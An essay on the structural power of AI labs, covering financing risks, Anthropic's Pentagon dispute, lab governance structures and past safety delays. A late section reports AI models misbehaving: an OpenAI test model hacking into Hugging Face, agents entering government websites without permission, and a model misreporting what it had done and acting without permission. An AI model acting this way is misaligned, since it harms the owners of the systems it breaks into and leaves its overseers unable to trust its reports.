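The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a "privileged position" in a market economy. Private companies decide how much to invest, whom to hire and where to build. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it can't easily order one to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Politicians tend to lose elections when the economy shrinks, so they look after business without being asked. In a 1982 essay, Lindblom compared the market to a prison because a reform that businesses dislike automatically leads to lost investment and jobs,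 even if no company means to punish anyone.

In *The Power of Business*, Fuchs and Lederer (2007) distinguish structural power from instrumental power, which comes from direct efforts such as lobbying and campaign money, and discursive power, which comes from shaping how people think about an issue. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland applies Lindblom's idea to Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg, where a social democratic government had to deal with Elon Musk. Tesla built most of the factory under provisional permits, before the state had finished its environmental review.

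Critics replied that Lindblom exaggerated how much companies' investment decisions drive the economy and underestimated what politicians can do to change those decisions. The political scientist Thomas Paster asks why, if employers are so privileged, capitalist countries adopted social benefits and workers' rights that raised labour costs. Structural power is also hard to observe, since a law that nobody dared to propose leaves no record.

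One way around that problem is to compare governments that depend on firms to different degrees. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke did this for the 2008 crisis in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014). Both governments wanted their large banks, including the healthy ones, to take public money. The American banks earned most of their income at home and could not risk defying their regulator, so they accepted. HSBC earned most of its income outside Britain and refused. The US government made a profit on its bank rescue, while Britain's lost money.

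The firms also depend on the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, most of their data centers and much of their revenue in the United States, so the US government has strong leverage over them. A smaller country that threatened to ban their models would have much less.

Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen found another source of influence in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020). Platform firms such as Amazon and Google gain political protection from consumers who use them every day and would resent a politician who interrupted the service. The protection weakens when a scandal makes people think as citizens rather than consumers, as the Cambridge Analytica affair did for Facebook. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so AI labs may have some of this protection too.

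### How the economy depends on AI

Many households own a stake in AI through their savings. In 2025 Gallup found that 62 percent of American adults owned shares, directly or through funds. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the whole US stock market has about $12,000 in Microsoft and Nvidia alone. The same fund's stake in Anthropic is small for a company of its market value, because many indexes count only shares free to trade. About $2,700 of the $100,000 would be in Anthropic if the index counted all its shares, but under $200 if it counted only the one-sixteenth that Anthropic sold to the public.

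Suppose a strict AI law knocked $4 trillion, or about 6 percent, off the value of US shares. Economists often estimate that households spend about 3 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. On that estimate, spending would fall by $120 billion, or 0.4 percent of yearly output, which is noticeable but not a recession. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would do much more damage, wiping out $20 trillion of American households' wealth and taking about two percentage points off growth.

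AI investment also adds to growth directly. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, though it was about 4 percent of the economy. The 92 percent figure overstates how much the country relied on AI. When a company buys $10 billion of chips made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion, and because statisticians subtract imports, GDP doesn't change. Furman also thought that interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower without the boom, which would have helped other industries grow.

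The newest dependence is on debt. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, credited AI investment with supporting global growth but called its financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a lab that uses the money to buy the chip maker's products. The Bank warned that such links make stress more likely to spread through the financial system.

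According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The AI industry, including chip makers and data center operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

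Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) put the cloud companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, an eighth of a year's US output. The total includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, so it measures what the companies might have to pay, not what they have lost. The Bank also reported that the effect on wider markets had been limited since July and that Britain's financial system was resilient.

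The Bank's warning is a reason to restrain AI borrowing early, while the damage would still be small. But restraint becomes more expensive with each year of borrowing, because more lenders and pension funds would share the losses. Lindblom's theory predicts that elected officials will usually give more weight to those losses than to the case for acting early.

### What "too big to fail" meant for banks

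The phrase "too big to fail" became popular in 1984, when US regulators rescued Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank. Banks are fragile because they fund long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. A large bank's failure also interrupts payments and causes losses at other banks. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, credit markets froze, and within weeks Congress authorized $700 billion for a rescue programme.

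Lenders charge a large bank less interest if they expect the government to rescue it, which amounts to a public subsidy for being large. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund estimated that this subsidy had been worth between $15 billion and $70 billion a year to big American banks. The prospect of a rescue also weakens the reason for caution that franchise value provides, because owners and lenders no longer expect to lose everything if the firm fails.

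Size may also have protected banks from prosecution. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told a Senate committee that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges could hurt the national economy. He later said that people had misread the remark and that no bank was too big to charge. His 2013 testimony is still one of the clearest cases of an official describing structural power while in office.

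The comparison fits AI labs only partly. Labs hold no deposits, so they can't suffer a bank run, and shareholders have supplied most of their money and would take the first losses. If OpenAI went bankrupt, another company could buy its data centers and models, and many customers could switch to Claude or Gemini within weeks.

AI labs do resemble banks in two ways. Lenders, landlords and chip suppliers have made plans that depend on payments from a few labs, so one lab's failure could spread losses widely. Companies may also come to rely on a lab's models for daily work, much as they rely on a bank for payments. The Bank of England listed shared AI technologies and providers among the links between financial firms. A regulator that switched off a widely used model overnight would disrupt every firm that relied on it.

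A government can still regulate a firm that is too big to fail, and it can punish the firm's owners while preserving what the firm does for the economy. In 2008 the US government took a 79.9 percent stake in the insurer AIG in exchange for saving it, and in 2010 Congress imposed stricter rules on the banks it had rescued.

### The 2025 dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, investors and perhaps the government would help finance its chips. She used the word "backstop" and described a guarantee that would make borrowing possible. At the time, OpenAI was discussing about $1.4 trillion of spending over eight years and had annualized revenue of about $20 billion.

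A federal guarantee would have been valuable to OpenAI. Suppose lenders wanted 9 percent interest on $100 billion for data centers but would accept 5 percent if the Treasury promised to repay them should OpenAI default. OpenAI would save $4 billion a year, and taxpayers would take on the risk of default.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But in late October OpenAI had written to the White House asking it to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. OpenAI also suggested federal loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. Altman said the company had discussed guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

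David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. On November 24, however, he cited a newspaper's estimate that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth, and wrote that a reversal would risk a recession. Sacks already favoured light regulation, so the economic argument may have been a convenient one. Still, the two statements are consistent, because he thought the country could withstand the failure of any one AI company but not the end of the investment boom.

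### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the strongest evidence that a high valuation does not protect a lab. In July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

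On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He also said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

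Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. Two weeks earlier investors had valued the company at $380 billion. Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

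| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| What Anthropic challenged | The order to all agencies, the ban on contractors and a designation under defense procurement law | A designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Ruling | August 27: illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | September 25: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
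| Practical effect | The government may not enforce the broad blacklist, but may choose other suppliers | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar it from defense work |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and that officials kept negotiating a contract afterwards. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority in the Washington case held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorized.

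Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

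The company's size helped it little in either court. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it described the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In California, government lawyers cited Anthropic's rising valuation as evidence that the blacklist had not hurt it. Lin answered that her temporary order had been blocking the blacklist since March. Without that protection, the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns.

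Yet when Anthropic listed, investors valued it at almost four times its February price. They apparently thought that the courts would limit the damage or that other customers mattered far more. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and listed possible nationalization among its political risks.

Dependence on a firm can thus lead a government to try to control it instead of deferring to it. The threat to use the Defense Production Act made sense only because the Pentagon wanted Claude, and even while blacklisting Anthropic, it required the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months. The dispute is also an awkward example of a government restraining a firm, because the government was punishing the company for keeping a safety limit.

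### The Federal Trade Commission and local voters

The FTC's investigation concerns safety more directly. In mid-October 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the demands covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives as the company began pitching its shares to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

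An agency afraid of upsetting the stock market would probably have waited a month. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, but the shares still sold above its first proposed range.

However, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek fines if the company violates that order, as the FTC did with Facebook. An order could still require a lab to run a safety programme and submit to outside assessments for twenty years.

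Local voters went further than any federal agency. On November 3, 2026, they decided 41 ballot measures on data centers in ten states, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures restrict construction, and opponents of the data centers complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Lindblom's theory helps explain why towns were less cautious than Washington. A data center employs few people once it is built, and most of the owners who profit from it live elsewhere, so a town that refuses one gives up mainly tax revenue. Even places that depend on that revenue sometimes restrict data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them, ended automatic approval for new ones in 2025. But a company that loses a vote can build in another town, so local refusals raise the cost of computing without limiting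 what a lab does with it.

### Which restraints a high market value deters

Officials have readily investigated, blacklisted or delayed individual labs. Each time, rivals could supply similar models, and the economy lost little. A trillion-dollar valuation seems to give a lab almost no protection from such action and may even attract it, because a famous company makes a better public example.

A rule that slows every lab at once is harder for officials to impose, because no rival could fill the gap and shareholders, lenders and suppliers throughout the economy would be affected at the same time. The US government has not imposed one. Structural power is only one possible reason, since Congress was also deadlocked and many officials feared falling behind China. Sacks's warning about a recession is direct evidence that fear of economic damage plays some part.

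A rule requiring all AI labs to pause might have a small direct cost. Based on the figures in Li Gan's race model, a one-month pause would cost OpenAI and Anthropic about $7.5 billion together. Officials have more reason to fear that investors would treat the pause as the first of many and sell their shares in every company connected with AI. A short pause with a published end date would frighten investors less than an open-ended one. A common rule is the cheapest way for labs to slow down, but their combined market value makes politicians more reluctant to try it than any other restraint.

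## Can a lab's legal structure protect safety spending from shareholders?

Without a rule that slows every lab at once, the people who run each lab decide how much it gives up for safety. Investors who bought shares in the hope of fast growth may want it to give up less. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual legal structures that limit those investors' power over that decision. At Meta and Google, the founders hold enough votes to outvote them.

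### What public benefit status requires

Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where most large US firms incorporate, must serve the financial interests of its shareholders. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued in Delaware, arguing that Meta's directors should consider the damage its apps did to the wider economy, since most shareholders also own stakes in other companies. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024, holding that the directors owed their duty to investors only as owners of Meta.

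Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh its stated purpose and the interests of people it materially affects. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not set how much weight each consideration gets, so directors could lawfully approve or refuse the $30 billion delay in the earlier example.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and they must own 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed on an exchange. At Anthropic's offer price, 2 percent of the company was worth about $30 billion, more than any single founder's stake, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Listing therefore gave thousands of investors the right to sue.

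Shareholders who sued over a safety decision would probably lose. A judge has to accept the directors' decision if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. Owning company stock does not by itself count as a personal stake. The same standard applies whether a shareholder thinks a delay wastes $30 billion or thinks a release is reckless. The company must report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but the law lets it judge its own performance.

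Directors of ordinary companies also have wide freedom to spend on safety, because they can defend most precautions as good for the company in the long run. Public benefit status matters when a precaution would plainly cost shareholders money, because it lets directors openly put another aim above the company's value to shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company cannot do that, and struck down a measure that Craigslist's founders had adopted to protect the site's community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder.

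Shareholders of a public benefit corporation still normally elect the directors and can remove them, however, so directors who are allowed to consider the public's interests still have good reason to please investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this problem as the reason for creating the trust, a body with no financial interest in the company. By default, shareholders can also drop public benefit status by a simple majority vote if the board proposes it.

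### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus separates the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
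| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together about 9 percent of the company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would cut their stake to under 2 percent but leave them with the same 50.1 percent of the vote. New share sales cannot dilute that vote. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, the votes of their special share are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders'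 votes.

Anthropic's largest outside owners, Amazon and Google, have no vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) put Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, all in non-voting Class N shares.

The trust has five positions, four of them filled in November. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them owns Anthropic stock, as the company noted when Bernanke joined. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

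They must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Nasdaq normally calls for independent directors on such committees, but exempts companies that a single holder controls.

The trustees' leverage comes from hiring and firing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), from the Wall Street Journal, reported that the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to warn the trustees about some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave them time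 to press their directors to block it.

The trustees have not always fully used their power to choose directors. One of their four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen by shareholders. The charter at the time gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie, so he and the two other shareholder-elected directors could have outvoted the trust's directors in most disputes.

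### How the structure can change

Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Class A holders alone would then elect the three directors. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace it. The trustees would keep their four seats, because their power does not expire.

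The rules for overruling the trust have changed over time and are harder to pin down. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the trust, set out three ways to amend it:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.
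- A supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees, as "a kind of failsafe". The majority needed would grow as the technology became more powerful.

The company's charter added another obstacle. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post by loops about an earlier version, found that changing the charter's provisions on the trust also required the approval of 75 percent of the board. Most directors owe their seats to the trustees, so that approval would be very hard to get. The post found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trustees and concluded that any such power had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026.

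Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees. If so, the power to override has moved from investors to insiders. Before the listing, critics worried that Amazon and Google could help assemble a supermajority, but the stock the two companies now hold has no general vote. The remaining danger is a dispute that sets the founders and employees against the trustees.

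### If public shareholders want a delayed model released

Suppose Anthropic's managers postpone a model's release for three months because it behaves dangerously in tests, and holders of 70 percent of Class A votes want it released immediately.

| What shareholders try | Who decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the release | Managers, supervised by the board | Managers can refuse |
| Pass a resolution | The founders, through their 50.1 percent | It fails, with 35 percent in favour |
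| Replace the directors they help elect | The founders again | All three keep their seats |
| Replace the other four directors | The trustees | Shareholders have no vote |
| Sue the directors | A Delaware judge | The directors win if they were informed and disinterested |
| Buy the company | The founders | A buyer of every Class A share would still have only 49.9 percent of the vote |

The resolution would lose even if every Class A holder voted for it. If the founders could not agree, their votes would also split 70 to 30 and the resolution would pass. Under Delaware law, though, the board manages the business, so a resolution about releasing a model would normally be only advisory. Even if shareholders won all three board seats decided in the general vote, they would still face four directors chosen by the trustees.

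Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who inside the company makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. In practice, managers would probably decide, and the board could overrule them or replace the chief executive.

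The same rules would also protect reckless managers from shareholders who wanted more caution. If the managers insisted on releasing the model and 70 percent of Class A votes opposed it, the founders could still outvote the opposition. The trustees would be the only check, and they would have to act through their four directors.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's directors once had even more legal power than Anthropic's trustees, but their decision to fire the chief executive was reversed within days. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. On November 17, 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company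 at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

An outside review later found that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how a board would handle a dangerous model, but much better evidence that a board's legal authority gives it little power if the staff can leave together and take the company's value with them. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they tried to remove a popular chief executive.

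In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a 26 percent stake. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation appoints and removes every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable explicit power. The agreement also gives the attorney general a reason to object if OpenAI abandons the agreement.

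If OpenAI's investors wanted a delayed model released, they could not replace the directors who disagreed. Altman or someone he designated would first decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and the Safety and Security Committee could still block the release.

The foundation has more to lose from a delay than Anthropic's trustees do. Its 26 percent stake is worth $325 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so a delay that cut the company's value by 2 percent would cost the foundation $6.5 billion. Many of its directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

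OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap between the foundation's board and the business's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the business's board without a vote.

The agreement may not last through OpenAI's planned listing. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen it if the structure prevented a good share price.

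### Founder control at Meta and Google

Founders of many technology companies hold shares with extra votes, an arrangement called dual-class stock. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15 percent of the company but has more than half of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own a similarly small stake in its parent company, Alphabet, and together hold about half the votes. Neither company has a body like the trust, so the founders can choose the whole board.

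Zuckerberg's position shows that protection from shareholders does not by itself lead to safety spending. In 2019, by press estimates, about 68 percent of outside shareholders' votes supported replacing him as chairman, but the proposal failed. Shareholders could not force him to put advertising revenue first, yet he rejected the ban on cosmetic surgery filters, and his company refused the extra wellbeing staff.

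Meta's share price constrained Mark Zuckerberg even though other investors lacked the votes to overrule him. Meta was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality, which many investors disliked, and in October 2022 its shares fell 24 percent in a day after a poor earnings report. Two weeks later Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts. He kept the virtual reality project but made many of the cost cuts investors had asked for. Employees paid in stock were also losing money, and a low share price makes it harder to keep them.

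Google DeepMind has no separate legal structure to protect it from its owner, Alphabet. Its founders spent years trying to negotiate one that would give the lab more independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without success. A decision by DeepMind to hold back a model therefore depends on Alphabet's managers.

Investors seem willing to accept weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4. Founders of the most promising companies can probably demand more control, so the figures do not prove that founder control improves results, but they do suggest that a lab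 can insulate its managers without driving investors away.

Anthropic's founders get their votes from a share with no claim on profits, so they can give away nearly everything else without losing control. Zuckerberg has to hold on to his shares to keep his votes, which ties his fortune to his control. If a founder gave 80 percent of a $20 billion stake to charity, they would lose $80 million from a 2 percent fall in the company's value, instead of $400 million. That weakens the financial motive to rush, but only if the founder does not mind the charities getting less.

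### What critics doubt

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before the listing, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. Part of this is now out of date, because the trustees have had the right to elect a majority of the board since February 2026 and public shareholders now have little power. But no trustee-appointed majority is publicly known to have forced a safety decision on unwilling managers, so nobody knows if one could.

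The lawyers replied that some override is sensible because trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and because investors would hesitate to fund a company that such a group could ruin. They described the trust as a modest experiment. Yet an override that protects the company from bad trustees also works against good ones, and outsiders who don't know its exact terms cannot tell how easily insiders could use it.

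Frazier made a more basic objection, calling the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees, which may have kept Anthropic's mission intact or made the trustees less independent. The same gamble applies to the founders, whose votes matter more for now. Defenders can answer that every company depends on the character of its leaders, and that the founders have at least pledged away most of their financial reward. However, the pledge does not show how they would decide under pressure.

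Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four sitting trustees built a career in AI safety research. They may still be good judges of whether managers are telling them the truth, which was the issue at OpenAI in 2023. But they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain what a worrying test result means.

Those staff own valuable stock. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, reported selling 830,000 shares on November 27 for about $75 million (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). He kept options on 11 million more, worth about $1 billion, so a 2 percent fall in the share price would cost him about $20 million on those options alone. Employees like him hold Class E stock, which gives them a say in the structure's protections. Many joined because they care about safety, and a catastrophe would make their shares worthless. But when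 they weigh a delay, they also stand to lose money if the share price falls, as other owners do.

Trustees own nothing that a delay would devalue, so they have no financial reason to oppose one. This may be the strongest argument for the trust, and it is also why an override by founders and employees would matter so much.

### Rivals and lenders

Outsiders can influence a lab through its need for money as well as through votes. After its listing, Anthropic's cash and unused credit fell about $180 billion short of the payments it has to make by the end of 2030. Revenue, loans or new investment must cover that gap as well as its running costs. Even a board that shareholders cannot remove has to persuade customers, lenders or investors to provide the money.

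The founders can sell new shares without losing control, but the price depends on what buyers will pay. Raising $100 billion would reduce existing owners' share of the company by about 6 percent if it were worth $1.5 trillion, and by about 9 percent if investors' disappointment with a delay had cut its value to $1 trillion. Employees would bear part of that loss and might look for jobs elsewhere.

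Suppliers can have more leverage through contracts than shareholders have through votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a model and missed such a target, it could lose funding just when its sales were weak. Some of this pressure eased when Google and the chip maker AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares at the listing, which gave Anthropic cash that had previously come with conditions. Zinner found that Google still offers another $10 billion on conditions, but noted that having contractual rights does not mean a supplier has used them as pressure.

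Debt also makes waiting more expensive. Anthropic can use Broadcom's $42 billion of notes to pay rent on its chips. The notes charge 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

No charter can stop customers from switching to a competitor. In Li Gan's race model, when a lab pauses on its own, most of its loss comes from falling behind rivals. Anthropic's founders and trustees can accept that loss, which directors who answered to ordinary shareholders might not dare to do, but they cannot reduce it. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would slow its frontier research only together with the rest of the industry, though the company did postpone one training run by itself a month later. Fear of losing a shareholder vote cannot explain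 its reluctance to slow alone, since its founders already had enough votes to win.

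## What have labs done when safety was expensive?

Labs have postponed, withheld or deliberately weakened models on several occasions, and these decisions are better evidence of what a lab will give up for safety than any charter. Useful points of comparison are what the lab gave up, how long the decision lasted, whether the lab could reverse it, who could verify it, and what the company was worth at the time.

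### Delays when the labs were small

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the full model nine months later. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the delay cost it almost nothing.

Anthropic gave up more in 2022. By that summer it had a working first version of Claude, but it kept the chatbot private to test it further and because it worried about starting a race. The race started anyway after OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023. Investors valued Anthropic at a few billion dollars at the time. Nobody knows how many of ChatGPT's users Claude would have won by coming first, but relative to the company's size, this may be the largest sacrifice any lab has made.

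### OpenAI's pause and the shelved model

In July 2026 an OpenAI model still in internal testing hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited that incident and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

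In late September, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company later said that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

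On September 28 OpenAI also scrapped the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company would work on the safety of later models instead. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

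OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited about two to six weeks longer than planned for a better model. If GPT-6.1 would have raised OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year by 10 percent, six weeks without it cost roughly $600 million, or 0.05 percent of the $1.2 trillion valuation investors were offering.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 back. Businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work, and the decision came a day before the White House accord. OpenAI seems to have judged the model against its predecessor more than against any fixed level of safety. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the replacement scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want. The replacement took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces,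 but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, a fault similar to one that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1.

OpenAI also cited safety when it ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. Sam Altman said in September that listing would be unwise while work on safety and alignment was unfinished, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026). People close to Anthropic argued instead that listing would help safety by exposing the company to more disclosure and outside supervision. Each argument suited the interests of the company it concerned. OpenAI's valuation target fell by a sixth between September and late October, so the company may also have had financial reasons to wait.

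### Moonshot's weaker hacker

The Chinese lab Moonshot reduced a model's ability rather than delay its release. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible 57.5-point improvement.

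The sacrifice was modest but real, since security professionals also pay for models that can find flaws. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, so anyone can now download and test the model. But a skilled user could also train the missing knowledge back in, and Moonshot can't recall the copies. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so it could still fix or withdraw the model.

### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

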